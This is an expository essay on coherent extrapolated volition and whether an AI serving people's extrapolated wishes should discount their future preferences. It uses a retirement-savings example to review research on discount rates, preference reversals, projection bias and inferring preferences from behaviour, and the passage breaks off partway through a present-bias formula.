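# Conflicts Between a Person's Present and Future Selves, and Whether Extrapolated Volition Should Discount Future Preferences

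## What extrapolated volition is and what it could mean to discount

People want different things at different times, and these wants sometimes conflict. Suppose Ruth, who is 40, wants to put $5,000 into a fund for her old age. Next year she will want to take the money out and spend it on a long holiday. If she does, at 75 she will probably wish she had left it alone. Economists study such decisions as intertemporal choices, which are trade-offs between gains and losses at different times. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how much a rational person should care about her own future.

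The same conflict arises in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm. One proposal is that a very capable AI should act on people's extrapolated volition rather than their instructions. Their extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, reasoned better and were more the people they wish to be. An AI that served Ruth in this way would have to decide whether to lock the fund, leave it open or try to persuade her to change her mind. It cannot simply find out what Ruth wants, because that depends on the year. We can call Ruth at 40 and Ruth at 75 different selves, meaning only that each is Ruth at one time, with the preferences she holds then.

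### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea of a volition with a much easier case. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. A helper who knows the diamond is in B but gives Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him.

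Yudkowsky gives four accounts of what went wrong. The first is that Fred will be disappointed when he opens A, and would have been happier with B. The second is that he will look back and wish he had chosen B. The third is that he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and guessed wrong about which box that was. The fourth is that he would have chosen B if he had known the diamond was in it. All four favour B here, so there is no need to choose between them.

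The four accounts give different answers in Ruth's case. Disappointment and hindsight concern what a later Fred would feel, while the other two accounts concern Fred at the moment he chooses. If the AI locks Ruth's fund, Ruth at 41 will be disappointed and will wish she had never started saving. If it leaves the fund open, Ruth at 75 will have the regrets. Ruth at 40 wants the money saved and, let us suppose, would still want it saved if she knew every relevant fact. Regret works as a test of Fred's request because all the later Freds would regret the same thing.

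Some volitions are much harder to work out than Fred's wish for box B. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code he would want a benevolent AI to run. Fred would need years of teaching before he could answer, and today's Fred might not recognise the man he had become by then. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, the answer would look obvious to him, but only after a long education. At long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible.

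Two other measures go with it. Spread is unpredictability in what the person would want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana tomorrow if offered one and complain if not. Muddle sounds like Ruth's trouble, but the banana case has one self who cannot be satisfied either way. Ruth at 41 and Ruth at 75 may each be perfectly consistent. (Yudkowsky describes all three measures as ad hoc and expected to replace them.)

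### The definition, phrase by phrase

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI act on humanity's extrapolated wishes where they agree. He defines it in one sentence, which he calls poetic, and then explains each phrase.

"Knew more" covers the case of Fred and the boxes. For Ruth, it might include knowing how long people in her state of health tend to live, or what the fund will be worth when she is 75. "Thought faster" covers better reasoning as well as quicker reasoning. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Another week's thought might similarly help Ruth find a cheaper holiday.

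"Were more the people we wished we were" is harder to apply. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would repudiate the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This works because Fred has a settled view about which of his motives he would rather be without, but Ruth may not have one. The phrase counts against the holiday if she wishes she were less impulsive and against the fund if she wishes she worried less about money, and she may well wish the first at 40 and the second at 41.

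The phrase "had grown up farther together" brings in other people, since Yudkowsky does not want the AI to model what someone would become alone in a padded cell. The AI then acts where the extrapolations converge, and otherwise keeps options open and waits for people to decide. It also looks for wishes that "cohere rather than interfere". This differs from counting votes, because Yudkowsky allows that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

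The definition ends by giving people a say over the procedure. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that Fred's volition should include only those desires that Fred would want it to include. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself. The rule about excluding desires matters a good deal for Ruth, because Yudkowsky has the AI settle which desires belong in the volition before it works out what the volition favours. That seems sensible for one person at one moment. Over a lifetime, it could let Ruth at 40 exclude next year's wish to spend before anyone has weighed it, or let Ruth at 41 exclude the wish to save, depending on the age at which the AI starts.

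Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary in an online reference work on AI alignment, reduces the changes to a single mind to three. The extrapolated person knows more, considers more arguments, and has more "reflectivity", which means self-knowledge and to some degree self-control. The summary's example of self-knowledge is a person who wants to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes the motive is goodness of heart. They would reconsider if they saw a printout of their emotions that showed bitterness towards people who wear green shoes.

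Arbital acknowledges in a parenthesis that adding self-control raises further questions about "which parts of the self normatively get to control which ...". Those questions make up most of Ruth's problem. More self-control would lead her to save, but only if someone has already classed the saving as her plan and the holiday as a temptation. A miser who can never bring himself to enjoy his money might need self-control to spend it. Knowledge and arguments can be added to a mind without first deciding which side of such a conflict should win, but it is much less clear that self-control can.

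### Discount rates and pure time preference

To discount something is to give it less weight because it lies in the future. Economists express the amount as a discount rate. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, give a simple case: if someone is indifferent between 100 widgets now and 120 widgets in a year, the annual discount rate ρ is 20 per cent, because that value solves

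100 = 120 / (1 + ρ).

If the rate stays the same every year, a benefit k years away has the weight 1/(1 + ρ)^k. (Measured rates often fall as the delay grows, which economists call hyperbolic discounting.) Over the 35 years between Ruth at 40 and Ruth at 75, a benefit keeps half its weight at a rate of 2 per cent a year, but less than one five-hundredth at 20 per cent. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, expresses the same relation as a discount factor, the most one would give up today to gain one unit later. In the widget case it is about 0.83. Greaves is discussing the social discount factor, which a benevolent planner would use for a whole population, whereas Ruth's is private.

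A high discount rate does not by itself show that a person cares less about the future. Suppose Ruth is indifferent between $100 now and a promise of $120 in a year. She thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that she will never enjoy the later money, because she may die or the payer may default, so the promise is worth $108 to her on average. She also expects prices to rise by 8 per cent, so $108 next year will buy what $100 buys today. Risk and inflation therefore account for the whole 20 per cent, and Ruth cares as much about her well-being next year as she does now.

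Pure time preference is caring less about a benefit only because it comes later, apart from any such reasons. In Ruth's example it is zero. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" for the preference for having utility (roughly, well-being) sooner. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, illustrates the same distinction with a restaurant voucher. A dinner tonight is safer than a voucher for the same dinner in a year, since the restaurant may close or the diner's tastes may change. Nobody disputes that these risks make it rational to prefer the dinner tonight, but philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to prefer it merely because it is sooner.

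A person may also seem impatient because she expects to earn interest. If she takes $100 now over $200 in ten years, she may expect to invest the $100 and finish with more than $200, which requires a return above about 7.2 per cent a year. Her choice may therefore reflect her opinion of the market rather than how she values her later life. This is one reason a person can consistently discount future marketed commodities but not future well-being, as Broome points out in *Discounting the future* (1994).

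A person can treat the years unequally without having a pure time preference. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, takes his account from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that "Hereafter as such" deserves neither less nor more regard than now. Sidgwick still allowed a person to prefer a present good because it is more certain, and accepted that a week ten years from now might matter more than a week now if she will then have greater means or capacities for happiness. On Brink's reading, she has equal concern for all parts of her life in both cases and is responding to real differences in how much good she can expect.

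These distinctions make pure time preference hard to observe. In an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma that Frederick and colleagues describe, 82 per cent of one group chose 100 florins immediately over 110 florins in a month. Another group had the same choice, but with only a 50 per cent chance of payment either way, and 39 per cent chose the earlier money. Much of the immediate reward's appeal seems to have been its certainty. The subjects in another study had lived through three-digit inflation, and in the cover story they were waiting for money from an institute that was "temporarily short of funds". Their discount rates were between 9 and 60 per cent, and Frederick and colleagues think it possible that none of that was pure time preference. An AI that inferred a discount rate from Ruth's spending could badly underestimate how much she cares about being comfortable at 75.

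### Three different things to discount

Changing tastes do not fit well with the other items on this list. If Ruth's tastes change before she uses the voucher, she will enjoy the dinner less, and an economist can record that as a lower expected benefit. But an AI that acts on what people want also has to know which of Ruth's wants to act on. So the question of whether extrapolated volition should discount future preferences could mean any of three things.

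They may mean Ruth's own pure time preference, if she has one. Suppose that at 40, fully informed and entirely calm, she would still rather have a smaller pleasure this year than a somewhat larger one at 75. The AI can respect this preference as part of what she wants, or remove it as a flaw that she wouldn't have if she reasoned better. This issue would arise even for a person whose preferences stayed the same from 20 to 90, as long as one of them was a preference for getting things early.

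Or they may mean the preferences that Ruth will hold later. Suppose she has no pure time preference, so she cares equally about every year of her life. At 70 she joins a strict religious order and wants her savings to go to it, which Ruth at 40 would hate. A discount rate on benefits doesn't determine how much the wishes of Ruth at 70 should count when the AI sets up the fund, because the two selves disagree about what the benefit is.

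The remaining possibility concerns how far to trust the extrapolation. The AI's picture of what Ruth would want after long reflection may be wrong, or may be so foreign to her that acting on it hardly feels like serving her. Yudkowsky therefore gives an extrapolated wish less weight the more distant it is, and reduces the weight of "do this" faster than that of "stop". By distance he means how much explanation she would need to accept the wish, which has little to do with years. Ruth at 40 needs no persuading that she will want to be warm and fed at 75, so that wish is close even though it is 35 years away. What she would think this afternoon if she had somehow absorbed all of moral philosophy may be very distant.

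A designer who fails to distinguish these can easily count the same doubt several times. Suppose the AI applies a pure time preference of 3 per cent a year to a benefit at 75, which leaves about 0.36 of its weight. It then halves the result because Ruth's later preferences are not her present ones, and cuts what remains by a fifth because the forecast is unreliable. That leaves about 0.14 of the original weight. Each step might be defensible on its own. But if the designer adopted the 3 per cent rate because people change and the future is uncertain, that rate already covers the reasons for the other two reductions.

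The answers can also differ. Someone may think it doesn't matter when a pleasure occurs, and still want the AI to ignore preferences that a cult will instil in her at 60. Someone else may give her own later preferences full weight but distrust any machine's prediction of them.

### A later self and an improved self

Yudkowsky's wording makes it easy to confuse the person Ruth will become with the person she would be if she knew more and reasoned better. He writes that a present whim counts for something, but may be outweighed if "your future self would predictably shriek in horror". He writes of CEV as a whole that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". When a reader asked how the extrapolation would work, he described an idealised procedure of inserting new knowledge into a mind, having the person sit down and think for a year, and seeing what they believe after "growing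 up for fifty years".

Ruth at 90 will also have grown up for fifty years. The procedure's fifty years contain only the learning and reflection its designers choose, while her real fifty years may include having a stroke, going through a bitter divorce and being misled by a salesman. People often become wiser with age, and Ruth at 75 will know what it is like to be old, which Ruth at 40 can only guess. But people also become frightened or fall for frauds.

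Arbital notes that "not every change is an improvement" and gives two reasons why an AI should not simply predict what civilisations will think in a thousand years and act on that. The AI's own actions would affect what they came to think, and even if the AI did nothing, people might by then have blundered into permanent bliss while trying to modify their own brains. Both reasons apply on a smaller scale to Ruth. The proposed remedy is to follow only changes that could count as progress, namely those that come from learning facts, considering a larger set of arguments, or understanding oneself better.

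Considering more arguments needs a further restriction, because some things change a mind without giving it a reason to change. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* separates valid arguments from "arguments that merely change our minds", such as a rotating spiral pattern that hacks the brain of anyone who looks at it. An argument is valid if it meets conditions that the person would endorse. The same page describes a pill that makes whoever takes it think it right to murder children. Someone considering the pill should not reason that the murders will be all right once she has swallowed it. Her standard of what is right comes from extrapolating her actual mind at the present moment, so taking the pill would not change it.

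That deals well with pills but less well with Ruth at 41, because she will actually exist. The AI will still be serving her, and she will have her own extrapolated volition, starting from the mind she has then. If her mind has changed only through learning, the two extrapolations may well agree, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

The preferences of a later self can therefore matter to the AI in two ways. They can be evidence of what an improved Ruth would want now, though they are only as reliable as the process that produced them. They can also matter because someone will hold them and have to live with the result, even if that process was poor. If a swindler has made Ruth suspicious of all banks by the time she is 75, her suspicion is poor evidence of where she should put her money at 40, but she will still be miserable at 75 if all of it is in a bank.

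So the AI needs to know why Ruth will want to spend the money next year. If a doctor tells her at 41 that she is unlikely to reach 60, she would probably have wanted the holiday at 40 too, had she known. If a salesman lies to her about the resort, her new wish is based on a falsehood, and the AI can treat it like Fred's request for box A. It is harder to know what to do in the ordinary case, where she learns nothing new, nobody deceives her, and she wants to spend the money just because it is there.

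## How to tell a real conflict from a mistake or a lapse

Ruth at 41 may want the money only because it is available, but the AI cannot learn that from her request. She would ask in the same words if her doctor had given her bad news, if she had misjudged at 40 what she would enjoy, or if she no longer cared about a comfortable old age. Her two selves really disagree in only some of these cases, so the AI needs to find out which case it is in.

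### Four sources of disagreement

Missing information, such as the doctor's news, is the easiest to deal with. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) defines a person's preferences as consistent over time if what she now wants done in any future circumstances matches what she will want when those circumstances arise. The circumstances include facts about her own body, such as a twisted ankle that makes exercise a bad idea. So the AI can test for a real conflict by asking Ruth at 40 what she would want done with the fund if she learned that she had only a few years to live, and telling her that the answer will not bind her. If she would want to spend the fund, she and Ruth at 41 agree.

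Ruth may also know all the relevant facts about her health and money and still be wrong about her future tastes. At 40 she longs for quiet, so she saves for a remote cottage, and at 75 she is lonely in it. Both selves want Ruth to enjoy her retirement, but the younger one is wrong about what she will enjoy. The AI can compare her forecast with the experience of people who retired to remote cottages, particularly those who also longed for quiet at 40. If she drops the plan after hearing about their experience, the conflict came from her mistaken forecast.

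Lapses come from steeply discounting whatever is not immediate. In January Ruth chooses the fund over a December holiday, but in December she books the holiday, although she has learned nothing new and her tastes are the same. The test is to delay both options equally. If she would again choose the fund once both were a year away, she changed her mind only because the holiday was near.

That leaves a lasting change of taste or values, such as Ruth's when she joins a religious order at 70. She wants the order to have her savings whether it will receive them tomorrow or in five years, and a decade later she is still glad. Ruth at 40 can know all this and still object. A preference that passes these tests is good evidence of a real conflict, though the AI may have to act before it can learn whether the preference lasts.

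Better information settles the case of the doctor's news, and may settle the cottage case if Ruth believes what the AI tells her. It helps much less with lapses, because most smokers already know what smoking does to them, and Ruth in December could probably recite her own arguments for saving. It also doesn't resolve a change of values, and can even reveal the conflict, since Ruth at 40 had no objection to the religious order until the AI told her that she would join it. The "knew more" part of Yudkowsky's definition therefore resolves neither the December booking nor the religious conversion.

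### Why preferences reverse

Whether discounting leads a person to change her mind depends on how the discount grows with delay. At 40 she can care very little about her old age, and at 41 just as little, without disagreeing with herself.

Psychologists often value a delayed reward with the formula

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience. The curve is a hyperbola, hence the name hyperbolic discounting. Suppose Ruth can have $50 on day 10 or $100 on day 14, and k is 1 per day, which is extreme but keeps the sums simple. On day 0 the $50 is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the $100 is worth 100/15, or about 6.7, so she plans to wait for the $100. On day 10 the $50 is there for the taking and worth 50, while the $100 is still four days off and worth 100/5, or 20. She takes the $50.

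This is a preference reversal. The four extra days matter little when Ruth has to wait ten days anyway (she divides by 15 instead of 11), but a great deal when the alternative is no wait at all (she divides by 5 instead of 1). Her preference switches on day 7, when both rewards are worth 12.5 to her. Hyperbolic discounting does not always lead to a reversal. Ruth abandons her plan and takes the $50 on day 10 only if k is above 0.25 per day.

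Exponential discounting keeps the rate constant, so V = Aδ^D, where δ is the discount factor for one day. On any day t up to day 10, the value of the $50 divided by the value of the $100 is

50δ^(10 − t) / 100δ^(14 − t) = 1 / (2δ^4).

The ratio doesn't depend on the day of the choice, so the ranking can never change. If δ is 0.9, the ratio is about 0.76, and Ruth prefers the $100 every day. If δ is 0.8, the ratio is about 1.22, and she prefers the $50 every day, which makes her more impatient but just as consistent.

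| Day of choice | $50, hyperbolic (k = 1) | $100, hyperbolic (k = 1) | $50, exponential (δ = 0.9) | $100, exponential (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| 7 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 36.5 | 47.8 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 65.6 |

The economist Robert Strotz proved the general result in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagines someone with a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period, who can revise the plan at any time. Today's best plan spreads consumption so that a little more would add the same discounted utility at every date. As each date comes closer, its weight changes. The old plan remains best only if the weights of future dates keep the same ratios to each other, which requires discounting at a constant rate. In his example, a person decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. He will stick to the decision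 in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years hasn't changed.

The proof concerns weights that depend on how far a date is from the present. Strotz also considers a man who looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. His reason for giving that date extra weight stays the same as it approaches, so it cannot cause a reversal. If Ruth wants to travel next year because her sister will turn 50, the AI should not mistake her preference for impatience.

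A reversal in what someone chooses is weak evidence of a lapse until the AI has ruled out other explanations. Ericson and Laibson point out that choices can reverse while preferences stay consistent, and they call the general pattern "present-focused" because the usual word, "bias", assumes a mistake. Suppose Ruth does not discount at all, but believes that any promise of money, however short the wait, has only a 40 per cent chance of being kept. On day 0, the promised $50 is worth $20 to her and the promised $100 is worth $40, so she prefers the $100. On day 10, she can take the $50 in cash, while the $100 is still a promise worth $40, so she switches to the $50. She would have said on day 0 that she would take the $50 in cash over the promise, so her earlier and later selves agree about what to do in every situation.

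According to Strotz, someone who expects to abandon her plan can respond in two ways. She can restrict her later choices, or she can rule out any plan she knows she won't follow and choose the best of the rest. Strotz took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest he could have used. He thought uncertainty about what they will want and what opportunities will come up keeps people from restricting themselves more often. So the AI can't conclude that Ruth never lapses just because she has never locked her money away.

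He also suggested, as a practical rule, that a person can probably divide resources among future dates as well as the state could if the earliest date is at least a couple of years away. On this rule, the AI should listen to Ruth at 40 about dividing her money between her sixties and her seventies, but be more wary of what she says about this summer. Two years may not be far enough. Even with the earliest payment a year away, Ainslie (2012) reports in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three often did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six.

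The rule is no help with the religious order, where Ruth at 40 is a party to the dispute. Strotz compared the person over time to a family of brothers. The eldest controls the income from an estate, and each year the eldest dies and the next one takes over with different favourites. Strotz concluded that the principle of giving consumers what they want has no meaning here, because it does not tell anyone which brother to obey. (He went so far as to call the individual over time "an infinity of individuals", but the argument requires only that the rankings differ.)

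### Pigeons, precedents and bargaining

Strotz relied on everyday examples. The psychiatrist George Ainslie looked for the same pattern in pigeons, whose choices can't be explained by a wish to look sensible to an experimenter. In *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974), he gave ten birds a little food at once if they pecked a key, and more food later if they did not. Most of them pecked it on more than 95 per cent of trials. Pecking a key of a different colour earlier in the trial prevented the immediate option from appearing. Three of the ten birds consistently pecked this earlier key, which forced them to wait for the larger reward. They left it alone when it had no such effect, so a liking for its colour doesn't explain their behaviour. Ainslie admits that only a minority learned to do this, but argues that no bird could have learned it unless its preference changed as the small reward came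 near.

*Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement* (Ainslie and Herrnstein, 1981) tested the reversal directly with six hungry pigeons. The birds chose between two seconds at a food hopper and four seconds there after waiting four seconds longer. The proportions are the same as in Ruth's choice between $50 and $100, with seconds in place of days. When the smaller reward came almost immediately, all six birds took it. Over 320 sessions and 11 months, the experimenters then varied the delay before both rewards, up to 12 seconds. Every bird switched to the larger reward at some delay of 8 seconds or less. When the experimenters cut the delay back to almost nothing, four birds returned to the smaller reward, but the other two waited for the larger one on every trial. The formula does not explain those two birds' choices, unless the experiment had taught them to wait.

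People can remove a temptation in advance, as the three pigeons did. They can also bargain with themselves, and *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (Ainslie, 2006) treats this bargaining as willpower. Ruth this month and Ruth next month both want the fund to grow, but each would like to be the only one who raids it. Ainslie calls this limited warfare and compares it to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but everyone does better if nobody cheats. A later self cannot punish an earlier one, so the deterrent is a loss of confidence. If Ruth raids the fund now, she has less reason to expect she will leave it alone next month. Ruth next month then has less to protect and is more likely to raid it too.

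Ainslie's best argument for this is a thought experiment about a smoker who is trying to quit and wants a cigarette. If an angel tells her that from tomorrow she will smoke a pack a day whatever she does now, she may as well light up. The same is true if the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today. Refusing makes sense only while her future smoking is in doubt, which suggests that the one cigarette matters mainly as a precedent.

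Hyperbolic discounting explains why thinking about precedents can change the decision. If k is 0.3 per day, $50 now beats $100 in four days, which is worth about $45 now. If Ruth will face the same choice again in ten days, the second $50 is worth $12.50 to her now and the second $100 about $19. When she decides both at once, the two small rewards total $62.50 and the two large ones about $64.70, so she waits. Exponential discounting never has this effect, because the ratio between small and large is the same in every pair. In an experiment by Kirby and Guastello that Ainslie describes, students faced five weekly choices between a smaller amount of money immediately and a larger amount a week later. They took the larger amounts substantially more often if they had to choose for all five weeks at once.

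This gives the AI another test, one that doesn't favor Ruth at 40. It can ask Ruth at 41, with the brochure in her hand, to decide what she will do this year and in each of the next twenty. If she keeps the fund, she would rather be someone who saves even when she is tempted, and the wish to spend looks like a lapse by her own standards. If she chooses the holiday every year, her values have probably changed. The test could be unfair to a single holiday, since spending once is different from spending every year. Ainslie warns that deciding by precedent has compulsive side effects, and a miser could use it to avoid ever enjoying anything.

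### How well people forecast their own tastes

People tend to know which way their tastes will move but underestimate how far. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, call this projection bias. In their model, u(c, s) is the enjoyment a person gets from consuming c in state s, which might be hunger, addiction or being used to a certain standard of living. Someone in state s′ who tries to predict her enjoyment in state s arrives at

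ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′).

If α is 0 she predicts correctly. If α is 1 she assumes that her tastes will stay exactly as they are.

They illustrate this with an experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen offered office workers a snack for the following week. Some workers chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and the snack would arrive at one of those same two times. Among workers who were hungry and expected to be hungry, 78 per cent chose an unhealthy snack, compared with 26 per cent of those who were full and expected to be full. Hungry workers who expected to be full chose the unhealthy snack 42 per cent of the time, so they allowed for the change but not by enough. Full workers who expected to be hungry chose it 56 per cent of the time, so they also allowed too little for the change. Putting these percentages into the formula in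 place of utilities gives a rough estimate for α of about 0.3 for the hungry workers and 0.4 for the full ones.

Owning something has a similar effect. In another experiment, people who had a coffee mug wanted an average of $6.37 to sell it, while people without one would pay $1.85. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask for $4.39. Each group expected the other's price to be closer to its own than it was, even though the experimenters paid both groups for accuracy.

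Predictions about illness are closer to Ruth's problem. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, people without kidney disease expected life on long-term dialysis to rate 0.39, and patients on dialysis rated it 0.56. The gap grew when other researchers made the scale more precise, which suggests that it didn't arise because patients understood the scale differently. Asking people to think carefully about how they would adapt sometimes brought their predictions closer to what patients report, so an extrapolation that gave Ruth time to think might correct some of her forecasts. But it should not assume that people always adapt, since people expect to get used to noise but seem to grow more irritated by it.

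Projection bias can also produce broken plans that look like lapses. Suppose Ruth gets used to whatever she spends. At 40 she eats out every week and plans to stop next year, but she underestimates how much she will mind stopping, and when the time comes she carries on. Loewenstein and colleagues show that a person whose spending is habit-forming can save less than she planned even if she does not discount hyperbolically. An AI that attributed the shortfall to impatience would offer Ruth a locked account, although she needed a better forecast of how much she would mind cutting back.

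Ruth's plans for age 75 depend on slower changes than hunger. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about change over ten years. In the first study, 7,519 adults filled in a short personality questionnaire as they were now, then again either as they would have done ten years earlier or as they expected to do ten years later. The researchers compared the predictions of people at each age with the memories of people ten years older, for example 18-year-olds' predictions with 28-year-olds' memories. The younger group expected less change than the older group remembered. The same gap appeared when 2,717 people rated the importance of values such as security and success, and when 7,130 named their best friend and favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday. For values and preferences, the gap was smaller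 among older people but still present among those over 50.

The illusion seems to cost people money. In a study of a further 170 people, some said what they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said what they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform in the coming week. The first group offered more than the second, presumably because they expected to go on liking the band.

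Jarrett (2013) objected in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the study by Quoidbach and colleagues relied on memory, and that measurements of actual change would be more convincing. People may exaggerate how much they have changed. The researchers had tried to check for this by comparing their results with a survey of 3,808 American adults who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where a higher figure means less change, actual change in the survey scored 0.52, remembered change in the study 0.51, and predicted change 0.65. This suggests that people remembered roughly how much they had changed and predicted too little future change. But the survey used a different questionnaire on different people, and covered only personality. For tastes, the researchers had to argue that people are unlikely to misremember who their best friend was.

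The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made a different objection, which Berreby reports. Someone can expect to change a lot and still correctly answer "the same" to every question about particular tastes. If each of five favourites has a 30 per cent chance of changing in ten years, "the same" is the best guess for each one, yet the chance that at least one will change is about 83 per cent. This is a serious problem for the study of music, food and friends, but not for a follow-up in which 1,163 people said only how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". The gap appeared again in that study. The samples are another weakness. Apart from the concert study, Quoidbach and colleagues recruited through a French television show's website, and about four in five participants were women.

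With evidence like this, an AI would be unwise to tell Ruth that she will join a religious order, but it could fairly advise her to leave more room for change than she thinks she needs.

### What behaviour can reveal

An AI that watched Ruth long enough might try to work out which of her choices were mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows how a program could do this in simple cases. Simulated people walk through a small town and choose where to eat. A doughnut gives pleasure at once and regret later, while a vegetarian meal is better in the long run. The simulated people discount hyperbolically and come in two types. The naive type expects to go on wanting what it wants now. It takes the shortest route to the vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in. The sophisticated type foresees that it would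 give in, so it takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The program works backwards from the route. It starts with many combinations of tastes, beliefs and discount rates, works out how a person with each combination would walk, and gives more probability to those that fit the observed route. A program that assumed good planning would conclude that the naive walker likes doughnuts, while one that allows for hyperbolic discounting can conclude that the walker wanted the vegetarian meal and slipped. The sophisticated walker's detour is even better evidence, because it takes longer and has no purpose except to avoid temptation. Ainslie had the same kind of evidence about three of his pigeons from their use of the early key.

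These inferences work because the researchers tell the program in advance what sorts of mistake people make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour cannot supply that part. They treat an explanation of behaviour as a pair, made up of a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The pair fits if p(R) gives the observed behaviour, in every situation. For any behaviour at all, at least three very odd pairs fit perfectly:

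- The person is perfectly rational, and wants nothing except to do exactly what she does in each situation.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing what she wants least, and wants the exact opposite.
- The person wants nothing, and acts as she does regardless.

More observations do not help, since all three pairs fit those too. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, also fails. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that reproduces Ruth's behaviour needs only a few more lines to specify that she wants to behave exactly that way. The odd pairs are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be. The sensible pair, on which Ruth wants to save and sometimes slips, is probably more complicated because it has to include extra information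 about which of her actions are slips.

Ruth's bank statements thus fit a woman who wanted to save at 40 and lapsed at 41, but they fit equally well a woman who had always wanted to pay $5,000 into a fund and take it out a year later. People dismiss the second explanation because they already share assumptions about what human beings want and how they go wrong. The proof allows an AI to use such assumptions, as Evans and colleagues did, but someone has to provide them. Asking Ruth doesn't remove this need, because her answers are also behaviour, and the AI must assume something about when she is sincere and knows what she wants.

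### Unstable judgements about kidneys

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) met the same difficulty in real data. They asked people to decide which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the years of life the patient would gain, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children, drinking habits and criminal record. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered so that participants would be less likely to remember their earlier answers.

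Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions. Only 132 completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and those who did all five took a little over eight days. Participants departed from their own more common answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. They changed their answers more when they found the choice hard, took many features into account and, to a lesser extent, thought for longer.

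The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how similar each person's models were across sessions. The similarity fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). They then split participants at the median on answer stability and on model stability. Of these participants, 147 were stable on both, 153 were unstable on both, and the two mixed groups had 49 and 55.

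Instability made people harder to predict. When one type of neural network was trained separately on each participant, its error rate was on average 0.16 higher in the group that was unstable on both measures than in the group that was stable on both. The difference was only 0.05 for a version of GPT-2, a small, old language model, trained on everyone's answers together, but it did worse than the individually trained networks in every group. Some of this error is unavoidable. If a participant chooses patient A on Monday and patient B on Wednesday from the same pair, a fixed prediction must be wrong once. But random answers alone would not make predictions get worse with time. In the most unstable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training when the networks were trained on the first, third or fourth session. The trend after the second session was weaker and not quite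 statistically significant.

The researchers could not tell why people had changed. Participants with stable answers, nearly half of the total, relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. If they were getting tired and taking short cuts, an AI should follow their earlier answers, but if they were working out what really mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that systems need to learn people's reasons as well as their choices, and suggest asking people directly about the changes. Their participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions over a few days. The researchers expect larger changes over longer periods, and Ruth's fund has to last for 35 years.

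## The savings case: a model and what saving programmes found

Keswani and colleagues found that people's judgements about kidneys had changed, but could not tell why. Savings provide researchers with more evidence, because plans, deposits and withdrawals are all amounts of money. Economists also have a simple model of how someone can undo her own plan without learning anything new.

### One extra discount on everything later

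The hyperbola that psychologists use gives every delay its own discount, which makes calculations over a lifetime messy. The present-bias model replaces the curve with a single drop. As Ericson and Laibson write it, a person's total utility at time t is

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …).

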